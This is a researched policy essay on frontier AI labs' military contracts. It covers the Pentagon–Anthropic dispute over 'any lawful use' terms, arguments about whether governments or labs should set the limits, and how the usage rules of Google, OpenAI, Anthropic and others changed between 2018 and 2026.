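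This objection weakens the case for the entente strategy more than the case for most individual contracts. A model that summarises intelligence reports brings AGI closer only through the revenue it earns.

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, questions whether China is a threat. It points out that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make it dangerous to others. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. The logic is sound, but Anthropic also cites China's hacking of foreign governments and companies, and its exports of surveillance technology to other autocracies. Those are good reasons to defend computer networks but weaker reasons to seek superiority in every kind of weapon.

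In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) accepts that the dangers are as large as Amodei says, but concludes that a closed coalition is too small to manage them. An engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders. Its members could not easily inspect laboratories elsewhere, and other countries would have little reason to obey rules they hadn't helped write. In the nuclear age, countries formed alliances, but they also created a non-proliferation treaty and an inspection system designed for rivals as well as friends.

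Ryan admits that inspection is hard in biology, where talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Amodei would like the whole world to join his coalition eventually, while Ryan wants rivals and poorer countries to help write the rules from the start. This disagreement over when to include other countries matters for a lab whose mission names all of humanity, because most people live outside the countries that would lead the coalition.

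### If the buyer changes

Current Affairs also objects to the actual customer, the American military. It describes that military as the world's most lethal, under a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission. If that description is right, "arming democracies" is a poor account of what the labs are doing.

Amodei agrees that democracies can misuse AI, and says some of their safeguards are already eroding. He worries most about having too few "fingers on the button". A government that wants to repress its people has always needed soldiers and police to carry out its orders, and some of them refuse. An army of drones could remove that check.

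Even a government that kept to the law could use AI to surveil its citizens. Amodei notes that the American government can already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. It could probably also record every conversation on the street without violating the constitution. Nobody could sort through that much material before, but AI could use it to infer each citizen's loyalties.

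He wants Congress to close the loophole for purchased data, and he wants courts or a legal review panel to have authority over autonomous weapons, perhaps through an off switch. He also wants people facing government action to have access to AI as capable as the government's. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* warns that small teams with "paper-era methods" can't review systems that work at machine speed, and OpenAI promises to help the overseers catch up.

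These are sensible proposals, but the military is already using the models. A lab that arms a democracy now is betting that the safeguards will be in place before somebody abuses what it sold. That risk remains even if it is better for Washington to have stronger AI than Beijing, because Washington could still use it on Americans.

### Conviction or convenience

The democratic argument is also good for business. The security document for OpenAI for Countries lists three principles for advancing OpenAI's mission abroad, and the first is to "extend and maintain our technology leadership". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI* suggests in its title that the company's patriotism is a sales tactic. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker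 Series*, the interviewer told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's "mission first" stance "all marketing", and asked for examples.

A company can profit from an argument that is true. A vaccine maker earns money when people believe in vaccines, and they should believe in vaccines. But outsiders can't learn much about a lab's motives from statements and sales that would look the same either way. They need conduct that is much likelier from a lab that believes the argument than from one that merely finds it useful. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

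*odds of conviction afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the conduct from conviction ÷ chance of the conduct from convenience)*

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Tarn, the invented lab, is sincere or only after money. The percentages below are invented too.

| What Tarn does | Chance if sincere | Chance if after money | Observer's new belief that Tarn is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
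| Signs a profitable contract with a democracy | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| Refuses a contract in public and wins new customers | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Refuses a contract at a clear loss, with no publicity | 60% | 10% | 86% |

A profitable contract or a popular refusal tells an observer little about a lab's commitment to its public mission. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms under threat is some evidence of commitment, but it is weaker evidence if the company gained as much as it lost by refusing, as Schneier on Security suggests it may have.

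The refusal suggests that Amodei means what he says about limits, but it isn't evidence that he believes in arming democracies, because a lab with no interest in arming them could have refused too. To show that belief, a lab would have to help arm democracies even when the work was unprofitable.

Amodei says Anthropic gave up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon award, though the figure is Anthropic's own. The company also had a commercial reason for the cutoff, because it accuses Chinese labs of copying American models by harvesting their answers.

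The day after Anthropic received the letter labelling it a supply-chain risk, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, offered to keep supplying the military at "nominal cost" during the transition to other suppliers. The offer is at best modest evidence of conviction, because a company hoping to win back its customer would make it too, and Amodei said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that Anthropic had wanted a deal "since the beginning". Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* described the statement as "corporate groveling".

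Quiet refusals would be more convincing, but outsiders don't hear about them. A lab could let an independent auditor see the contracts it turned down, or publish them a few years later. A better test might be whether the lab would sell to a rich government that is friendly to Washington but represses its own people. A lab that sells to the military because it believes in democracy should turn that customer down, even though it would lose the money and might annoy its own government. If democracy is only a sales pitch, the lab would probably make the sale and justify it by citing strategic alignment.

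## The case that governments, not labs, should set the limits

The Pentagon's leaders don't think a lab should decide which military uses of its AI to allow. They see the problem as a private company imposing its own ethics on an elected government's armed forces. Critics and defenders of the contracts disagree about which uses to allow, but most of them assume that the lab should decide.

On 27 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced in a post that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Nguyen, 2026) reproduces the post.

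Emil Michael, the under-secretary who negotiated with the labs, had made the same case more calmly earlier that month. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he said that Congress passes laws, agencies write regulations and people comply. In his view, a company that adds its own policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" is taking over elected officials' job.

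On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him on the reasons. He said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, and asked, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?"

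Anthropic describes much narrower limits. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company says it supports every lawful national security use except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Both descriptions have some basis. Breaking Defense notes that Anthropic's general usage policy prohibits designing weapons and tracking people for battlefield management, and Michael says he found similar bans in the contracts he inherited. By the time the talks collapsed, Anthropic was asking only for the two exceptions. The difference matters because a supplier that excludes two uses is far more useful to an army than one that forbids all weapons work.

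The Pentagon's case depends on whether voters can hold the military to account, whether commanders need tools that no supplier can withhold, and whether existing law is strict enough.

### Who answers to the voters

Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, says decisions about military AI should be "in the hands of the people", according to Fortune (2026). He argues that even simple-sounding limits conceal policy decisions. For example, if a company allows autonomous systems only for defence, somebody has to decide whether they may protect a ship that is taking part in an attack, or a carrier group parked off the coast of a country that considers it a threat. Luckey thinks people whom voters can remove should make those decisions.

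In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, independent technology analyst Ben Thompson quotes Luckey at length and largely agrees with him. Thompson asks what should determine how AI may be used, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. The public didn't elect Amodei and can't dismiss him.

This is a good reason to prefer officials to executives, but somebody still has to interpret "lawful", and under the Pentagon's terms that would usually be its own lawyers. Thompson himself recalls that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, has been "aggressive and creative" in deciding what surveillance law allows. The public learned the extent of this only because Edward Snowden leaked the agency's secrets.

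Voters can't punish a decision they never hear about. For classified programmes, accountability depends on the few members of Congress who can examine them, and those members can say little in public. Hegseth placed some of the planned projects in his January 2026 AI strategy for the Department of War in classified annexes.

The technology writer Gruber (2026) points out that Congress has also played almost no part in the dispute, although he too reads Thompson's essay as a case against rule by corporations. The demand for "any lawful use" contracts appears in Hegseth's strategy, not in a statute. Some elected politicians opposed it. On the day of Hegseth's announcement, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter telling him that decisions to use deadly force "must remain in human hands". Hegseth can speak for the executive branch, but Congress's inaction doesn't give him the authority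 of the whole American people.

The podcaster Wiblin (2026) cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to favour letting AI companies restrict military use of their tools as to favour letting the military use them however it wants. A poll isn't an election, and people who want limits might prefer Congress to write them, but the result makes it hard to claim that the public wanted the limits removed.

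A more basic objection is that any seller may decline a sale. Wiblin thinks Luckey confuses voters' right to control their army with a right to make a particular company work for it. A company can refuse that work without taking control of the army. Amodei accepts that the buyer may choose too, and wrote that choosing contractors is "the Department's prerogative", according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*. A speaker in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* agrees with the Pentagon that Amodei should not decide when autonomous weapons are ready, and that it could reasonably reject his terms. He questions only the punishment. The democratic argument gives the government good reason to buy elsewhere, but little reason to penalise a company that won't sell.

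A lab's refusal becomes a veto only if the buyer has no other supplier. That was a real concern at first. Fortune reports that Michael was shocked to learn how heavily the department relied on Anthropic. By September, he confirmed that 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, as *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports. Hegseth's charge would be strong again if one lab pulled far ahead of the rest.

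### A supplier that might stop

Michael says he needs "a reliable, steady partner" who is "not going to wig out in the middle" (Gairola, 2026). He compares AI to aircraft, saying that Boeing doesn't tell the Pentagon where to fly the planes it has bought.

Michael gave two examples on a podcast, which CDR Salamander (2026) transcribes in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. In the first, a swarm of drones approaches a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep, and AI has to pick out the real drones from the decoys and aim a laser at them. In the second, an officer has two minutes to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile. Michael says that Anthropic's answer to the missile case was to call the company, and that Anthropic later denied this. In another account, in The Republic, he says Anthropic offered an exception for the missile and then one for the drones.

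His complaint in that second account is more persuasive than the story about the phone call. He said exceptions don't work because he can't predict what the military will use AI for over the next 20 years. If a contract bans a broad class of uses and lists exceptions, the supplier has the final say over every case that nobody foresaw, whereas an "all lawful uses" clause gives the military that say.

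CDR Salamander, a military blogger who agrees with Michael, recalls similar trouble as a planner with the international force in Afghanistan. Some governments did not let their troops leave their bases. In his example, only 100 of a district's 2,500 soldiers can go on combat missions. Such restrictions are surely maddening, but the alliance still accepted the troops and planned around the limits because limited help was better than none. The Pentagon seems to have made a similar judgment about Claude. It used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites.

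Michael's comparison with aircraft also has a problem. Boeing can't easily change a plane after delivery, but Hegseth's strategy calls for the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, so the Pentagon depends on what its supplier decides next. In Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, the government's lawyer warns of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic replies that it can't control its models once running in classified settings, and Wiblin adds that Anthropic's contract did not let it cut the military off suddenly.

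Those answers cover the model in use today but not its successor, so the Pentagon's worry is reasonable. The worry applies to every supplier, though, since any lab could withhold its next model, double the price or go bankrupt. A buyer can reduce that risk by keeping a second supplier and requiring the first to give notice before it leaves.

Michael is also concerned about the written principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that the company uses to train Claude. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that he objects to "a different policy preference that is baked into the model". A model with the wrong scruples might refuse an order at a critical moment. But the need for reliable tools also supports Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons, because Anthropic objects to them on grounds of reliability. An unrestricted licence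 would prevent Anthropic from withholding Claude, but Claude could still mistake a school bus for a missile launcher.

### Whether "lawful" is limit enough

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked four labs to accept "all lawful purposes", even for weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations. Michael is open to safeguards but wants them "tuned for military applications". He says the country already has "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and the department has plenty of regulations on autonomous weapons. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department had "no interest" in either of the uses Anthropic wanted to exclude. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little for the time being, and the dispute was mainly about who writes the rules.

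Surveillance law still lets the government buy Americans' data without a warrant, a loophole Amodei wants Congress to close. Thompson largely concedes the point, writing that many supposed safeguards were just the effort surveillance used to take, which AI removes. He wants new laws and stronger oversight, because he thinks relying on an unelected executive leads to an "even more despotic future".

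New law is the right remedy in the long run, but a lab has to answer the Pentagon before Congress acts. Refusing for now leaves Congress free to approve the use later. If the lab agrees and the government compiles a profile of every citizen, a later ban may not undo the damage. That difference favours refusal while the law is unsettled, at least where the government has no urgent need for the tool.

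The blog Birchtree goes further, but exaggerates, in arguing that with no laws around AI, "anything legal" covers basically everything. Deliberately killing civilians is a crime whatever the weapon. Defense One (2026) explains more precisely that under an "any lawful use" clause, AI has to meet the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, rather than a special higher one. Whether that standard is enough depends on whether AI brings new dangers. The same rule may cover an officer who approves one bad strike and a system that repeats the error a thousand times in an hour, but the system can do far more harm before anyone notices.

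A different weakness of the regulations on autonomous weapons is that the department writes them and can change them, so a lab that accepts every lawful use also accepts any use that officials make lawful later. Hegseth's strategy set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", and ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with his directives. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The board can't waive an Act of Congress, so surveillance statutes are safer from it than the department's own rules. None of this proves that anyone has weakened the rules on autonomy, but Michael says the military is still developing procedures for different levels of autonomy, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

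Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits in a contract, as protection against a less scrupulous successor. Luckey could answer that such limits would bind a future elected government, which is exactly what he objects to. Still, a contract doesn't bind the government for long if the government can end it.

OpenAI takes a middle position, saying that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone" (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the red lines in OpenAI's contract go beyond existing law, the Pentagon has accepted the kind of limit it called undemocratic when Anthropic asked for it.

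### Authority or force

Thompson has a harsher argument, which he says has nothing to do with belief in democracy. Amodei once compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, he writes, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. He concludes that Anthropic must accept a "subservient position" or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

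Wiblin replies that this may predict how powerful states behave, but it doesn't show that anyone should approve. He also doubts that it explains the Pentagon's conduct. A government that feared a private superweapon would presumably regulate the whole industry, but this one punished a single lab. OpenAI and xAI offered the Pentagon looser terms, but that would do little to make them safe if the worry were private military power. If Thompson is right about the motive, a lab that drops its limits has given in to force, which is weak evidence that society made the decision.

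### When dropping a limit is deference

If the democratic argument is right, a lab that drops its limits because the state demands it is letting society's representatives decide, which is not a betrayal of society. The lab may even be keeping its mission. OpenAI warns in its Charter against uses of AI that unduly concentrate power, and a chief executive who could overrule an elected government would have a great deal of power.

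This defence works only if there is a democratic decision to defer to. Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical lab, forbids customers to profile citizens in bulk. Its government asks it to lift the ban so officials can profile everyone in the country using purchased location and browsing records. The practice is lawful, but most citizens oppose it.

| How the practice came to be lawful | Has Tarn deferred to democratic authority by lifting its ban? |
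|---|---|
| The legislature debated it in public and voted to allow it | Yes. Most citizens dislike the result, but they can vote for people who will reverse it. |
| No law forbids it, and ministers announce it openly | Partly. Voters can react, but their legislature has not approved it. |
| No law forbids it, and officials do it in secret | No. Tarn has deferred to officials whom nobody outside can check. |
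| The legislature allowed it, and officials use it to track the opposition before an election | No. The practice weakens the voters' power to reverse it. |

The United States is somewhere between the second and third rows. The purchases are public knowledge, and members of both parties in Congress have opposed them, but voters can't see what a classified model does with the records. A lab that lifted such a ban today could claim to have deferred to the government, but hardly to society.

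Even an open vote can decide only whether the government may do the profiling, not whether the profiling is good for people. Tarn promised to care about what is good for people, so it could accept the vote and still decline the work. The vote also covers only one country. If the model profiles foreigners, they had no say in the vote, but a mission that covers all of humanity includes them.

The lab's reason for lifting the ban matters too. The investor Marc Andreessen complained that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it, and Wiblin answered that people can support safety laws without supporting every demand an official makes. Andreessen's charge of inconsistency is more useful when applied to the labs. If Tarn cites democracy when the army asks for fewer limits, but lobbies against every bill that would reduce its sales, it probably defers to the army more because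 of the contract than out of respect for voters.

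## How the labs' rules and contracts changed, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Google published its limits on military work on a public web page. By 2026 the limits that mattered most were in contracts, and a senator was still asking the Pentagon to show her the text. Critics claim that a lab's limits give way one step at a time. Over these years the limits did mostly loosen, with a few exceptions, but the record provides much less evidence about why.

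### Google's 2018 pledge

In June 2018, Google published seven principles for its AI work and listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy. These included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others to do so, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reports that, days earlier, Google had confirmed it would not renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the military. The work was part of Project Maven, which Google's staff had protested against.

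Google promised to keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Tarn, the invented lab, could probably have signed its logistics contract under Google's rules, but not its targeting contract.

The pledge also left Google leeway. A general chatbot's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, even if an officer uses it to plan a raid. A strict reader could answer that the officer's version is an "implementation" that facilitates injury, but Google would have decided. It had also said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

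### A deleted ban and some exceptions

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI replaced this with a rule that users must not "use our service to harm yourself or others", which gave "develop or use weapons" as an example but no longer mentioned "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept revealed it in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

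OpenAI first said it had wanted to make the page clearer and more readable. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. He gave another reason for the update in a later email, saying that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update was meant to provide "the ability to have these discussions".

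Khlaaf told The Intercept that the old policy had clearly ruled out military work, while the new one stressed "flexibility and compliance with the law". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons, narrowly defined. She called that distinction disingenuous because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes the command structure. She has a point about targeting software, but an army also depends on payroll software, and a rule that treats the two alike gives a lab little help in deciding which contracts to sign.

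OpenAI's old ban may have restricted military use less than its wording implied. When The Intercept asked the company in 2023 whether it would enforce the ban, it would not say. Custom chatbots built on ChatGPT suggested that military staff were already using it for paperwork.

Anthropic instead kept its general rules and added exceptions for governments. In June 2024 it announced that selected agencies could use Claude for lawful analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned designing or using weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations. That November it joined Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies on classified systems.

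Anthropic, the lab that later fought hardest over its limits, was also the first to become deeply involved with the military. Its model Claude ran on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Maven grew out of the project Google had left. For a time, Claude was the only AI model available on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Valinsky's *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*.

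Those limits still allowed many military uses. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Anthropic's two prohibitions don't cover picking out targets for officers to approve.

In November 2024, Meta also announced an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors to the ban on military uses of Llama, its family of open-weight models. Anyone could already download Llama, so Meta had no practical way to keep an army from using it, but the exception let defence contractors use it without breaking the licence.

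OpenAI's next step was harder to reconcile with its own rules. On 4 December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril to improve systems that protect American and allied personnel from drones and other aerial attacks, in a statement reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024), OpenAI's technology would help Anduril's systems detect and respond to these threats, and OpenAI would train its software on Anduril's data.

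Eleven months earlier, Felix had listed uses that OpenAI disallowed for everyone, "including by the military", among them using weapons and destroying property. A system that shoots down a drone seems to do both. OpenAI could reply that its software only spots the drone, or that stopping an attack on soldiers is not the kind of harm it had meant. Both replies are reasonable, but either one requires OpenAI to read "weapon" or "harm" more narrowly than its spokesperson had in January.

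### Google drops its list

On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. Hassabis and Manyika announced the new principles near the end of a long progress report, Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that Google was updating its principles "to focus on three core tenets": innovation, responsibility and collaboration. They did not mention weapons, surveillance or the list of excluded uses.

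Comparing the 2018 list with the replacement text, Google's *AI Principles*, shows what survived.

| Excluded in 2018 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause "overall harm", unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Kept as a general test. Google will deploy AI where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". |
| Weapons, and technology meant to injure people | Gone |
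| Surveillance that violates international norms | Gone |
| Technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Softened. Google will use human oversight and other checks to "align with" these principles. |

Google replaced two flat prohibitions with a test that weighs benefits against risks. Its employees could reject a proposal for a missile guidance system under the 2018 list without estimating either. Under the new principles, they have to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and the customer will argue for the benefits. Google also has a financial interest in the decision because it would earn the fee if it accepted the work.

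Hassabis and Manyika justified the update by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that bodies such as the G7 had published common standards, and that countries were competing for leadership in AI. The first reason has some force, because a ban on "weapons" is hard to apply to a model that has so many uses. The second is weaker, because a general framework for managing AI's risks doesn't replace a promise not to build weapons with it. The third is the democratic argument again, and it would support making an exception for democracies rather than removing the whole ban.

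Google also said it would consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on general-purpose technology. This factor dates from the 2018 principles and still distinguishes an ordinary subscription from a system built for one military command, but it is only one of the factors Google promises to consider.

### The contracts of July 2025

OpenAI won its award in June 2025. The Pentagon said OpenAI would develop prototypes "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", according to Dawn's *US defence department awards contracts to Google, Musk’s xAI*. On 14 July CDAO announced all four awards together and said the labs would develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

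On the same day, xAI launched "Grok for Government", a set of products for local, state, federal and national security customers. Unlike Google and OpenAI, xAI appears to have had no public ban on military work to repeal. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher at the Cato Institute, told Reason that the company has released "startlingly little documentation" on its values. Perversely, having made so few public commitments makes it harder for critics to hold xAI to account.

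Documents that The Intercept obtained with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology show that the labs had a closer relationship with the military than an ordinary software supplier has with a customer. The labs agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". "Warfighting" could cover anything from a maintenance schedule to a plan for an air strike, and the published passages don't specify which.

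All four contracts also set up an exchange of information. The labs would brief the Pentagon on how well their models performed, what the models might soon be used for and where the technology was heading. They would also comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. Google agreed to provide briefings, some of them classified, on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", and to run seminars on responsible AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies would join military officers in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as a game. The labs would also supply the risk forecasts that Khlaaf called a conflict of interest.

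In return, the Pentagon could give the labs data sets for testing models on military tasks, and briefings on its missions and the threats it faced. The stated purpose of the briefings was "to inform development / release of technologies". This may be the most important phrase in the documents, because it allows military needs to influence what a lab builds in the first place. A lab that learns in a classified briefing that the army struggles to identify vehicles in poor satellite images might start working on that problem, and use the test data to measure its progress. This adds to the incentive problem described earlier, that a lab can measure its sales but not its progress on its public mission. With the Pentagon's test data, it can also measure its progress on military tasks.

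The same phrase could also encourage caution, since a lab might hold back a feature after hearing how a hostile state would use it. The contracts permit these briefings, but they are not evidence that any took place or that a lab changed its plans because of one. Still, the buyer can help inform development under this arrangement, so it doesn't quite fit the ordinary picture of a lab that develops a general model and then finds a military buyer for it.

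The government blacked out large parts of the documents. Later versions of the contracts added items to the list of what the Pentagon was buying, but the government removed their descriptions, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality. Outsiders can therefore read the original terms fairly well but hardly any of the later additions. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology told The Intercept that the public deserves to know "how and under what constraints" the Pentagon is using the technology.

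### The classified agreements of 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon released Hegseth's AI strategy, which required "any lawful use" terms. Lee, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, saw the strategy and the announcements around it as an opportunity for technology companies outside the traditional defence industry. For the labs already under contract, the next opportunity was on the classified networks, where only Claude was running.

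xAI got there first among Anthropic's rivals. A July letter to Hegseth from Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, cites a report of 23 February that xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok, its model, in classified systems. Four days later, as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI signed its own agreement.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, OpenAI said it had stayed out of classified work until the deal because it did not feel its safeguards were ready, and that it had been working hard to prepare them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the deal as "definitely rushed", The Intercept reports. His description doesn't contradict the company's explanation, but it makes that explanation less reassuring.

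OpenAI published extracts from the contract, which is more than its rivals have done. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI also listed three red lines. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the agreement required "human responsibility for the use of force".

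The wording on surveillance changed within three days. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but left unclear how much constraint would make monitoring acceptable. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional language, which forbids anyone to use the system intentionally for domestic surveillance of Americans. The new text also covers personal data that the government buys, a loophole that had worried Amodei. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. These changes tightened OpenAI's limits on paper, so a lab's limits do not always loosen.

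The agreement lets OpenAI send engineers to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations around the world, to help government employees install and use the system. OpenAI lists its cleared staff among the safeguards.

An engineer who helps a commander can still notice when something is wrong, but she is a poor choice as the main check on him because her success depends on his being satisfied with the system. OpenAI partly answers this worry by saying that separate safety and alignment researchers with security clearance will also be "in the loop", but it has not said what they can do if they object.

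On the morning of 1 May the Pentagon announced its next agreements, with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia. Oracle joined a few hours later. Google's deal had become public earlier in the week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

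The final announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", a generous label for some of them. Michael himself described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and Warren pointed out that Reflection had not publicly released a model. OpenAI, Google and xAI's new owner had taken part in the 2025 contracts as leading AI developers, so the May announcement widened work they were already doing.

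The agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems, and permit "lawful operational use". According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon did not say when the models would arrive or how much it was paying, if anything. A spokesperson said that some of the companies were still finalising the details.

Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July. She wanted to know whether the terms were identical, whether any company got wording that the Pentagon had refused to Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. She firmly opposes the administration and called the war in Iran illegal, but a supporter of the contracts might ask the same questions. Outsiders cannot yet compare the eight agreements. The Intercept found no "System Oversight" section like OpenAI's in the xAI and Google documents it received, but the government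 had not yet released either company's classified agreement, which might contain one.

### Models tuned for the military

In September 2026 Vincent reported that military-tuned versions of frontier models had recently come online on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. More than 1.3 million people had used the platform by May, according to the War Department. For classified work, soldiers who used Maven could now choose between ChatGPT and Grok. Michael, who was not a neutral judge because he had just spent months replacing Anthropic, said that the soldiers liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either.

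Much of this use is routine. One official told Vincent that his staff may not bring him work until they have run it through AI at least once. Another official, who pays for Claude at home, said that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes with it. That official also complained that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil, although the Pentagon had boasted in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. The software officials have at work evidently falls short of what the press releases describe.

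Outsiders don't know what the tuning changed. It might have taught the models military abbreviations or made them refuse fewer requests, as Anthropic advertised for its own government models. *Reason* cites a report in *The Verge* that those models have "looser guardrails", and adds that Anthropic has not published the modified principles it uses for them. OpenAI denies supplying "guardrails off" models and says it retains full control of its safeguards, though a draft of its contract had included a request for "minimal refusal rates".

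Tuning can change what a lab permits without changing its public rules. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* still forbid customers to use its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use", and specifically include conventional weapons. Yet its July 2026 principles for national security work allow targeting projects after extra scrutiny. The public policy now mostly describes what customers other than the military may do, so someone who read only that policy would misunderstand what OpenAI will do for an army.

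### Which changes count as abandonment

A lab can abandon its mission by rewriting it, reinterpreting it, breaching it or losing the power to refuse. Google and OpenAI both deleted a ban, but the two changes belong in different categories. Google's ban was part of its published principles, which were its promise to society, whereas OpenAI's ban was a rule for customers, and the company's Charter had never mentioned armies.

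| Change | Closest meaning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deletes "military and warfare" (January 2024) | Reinterpreting | The mission stayed the same, but OpenAI now took it to allow some military work. |
| Anthropic makes exceptions and deploys Claude through Palantir (2024) | Reinterpreting, slightly | Anthropic kept its ban on weapons design and could still refuse other uses. |
| Meta opens Llama to defence users (November 2024) | Reinterpreting | Meta had lost most of its power to refuse when it released the model for download. |
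| OpenAI joins Anduril (December 2024) | Reinterpreting | The work fits a mission of protecting people, but strains the company's rule on weapons. |
| Google drops its list (February 2025) | Rewriting | Two published promises disappeared. |
| Four labs sign with the Pentagon (mid-2025) | Reinterpreting, at least | The redactions hide whatever might amount to a breach. |
| OpenAI signs for classified networks (February 2026) | Losing some power to refuse | It accepted "all lawful purposes", but it runs its own safeguards and can leave if the Pentagon breaks the terms. |
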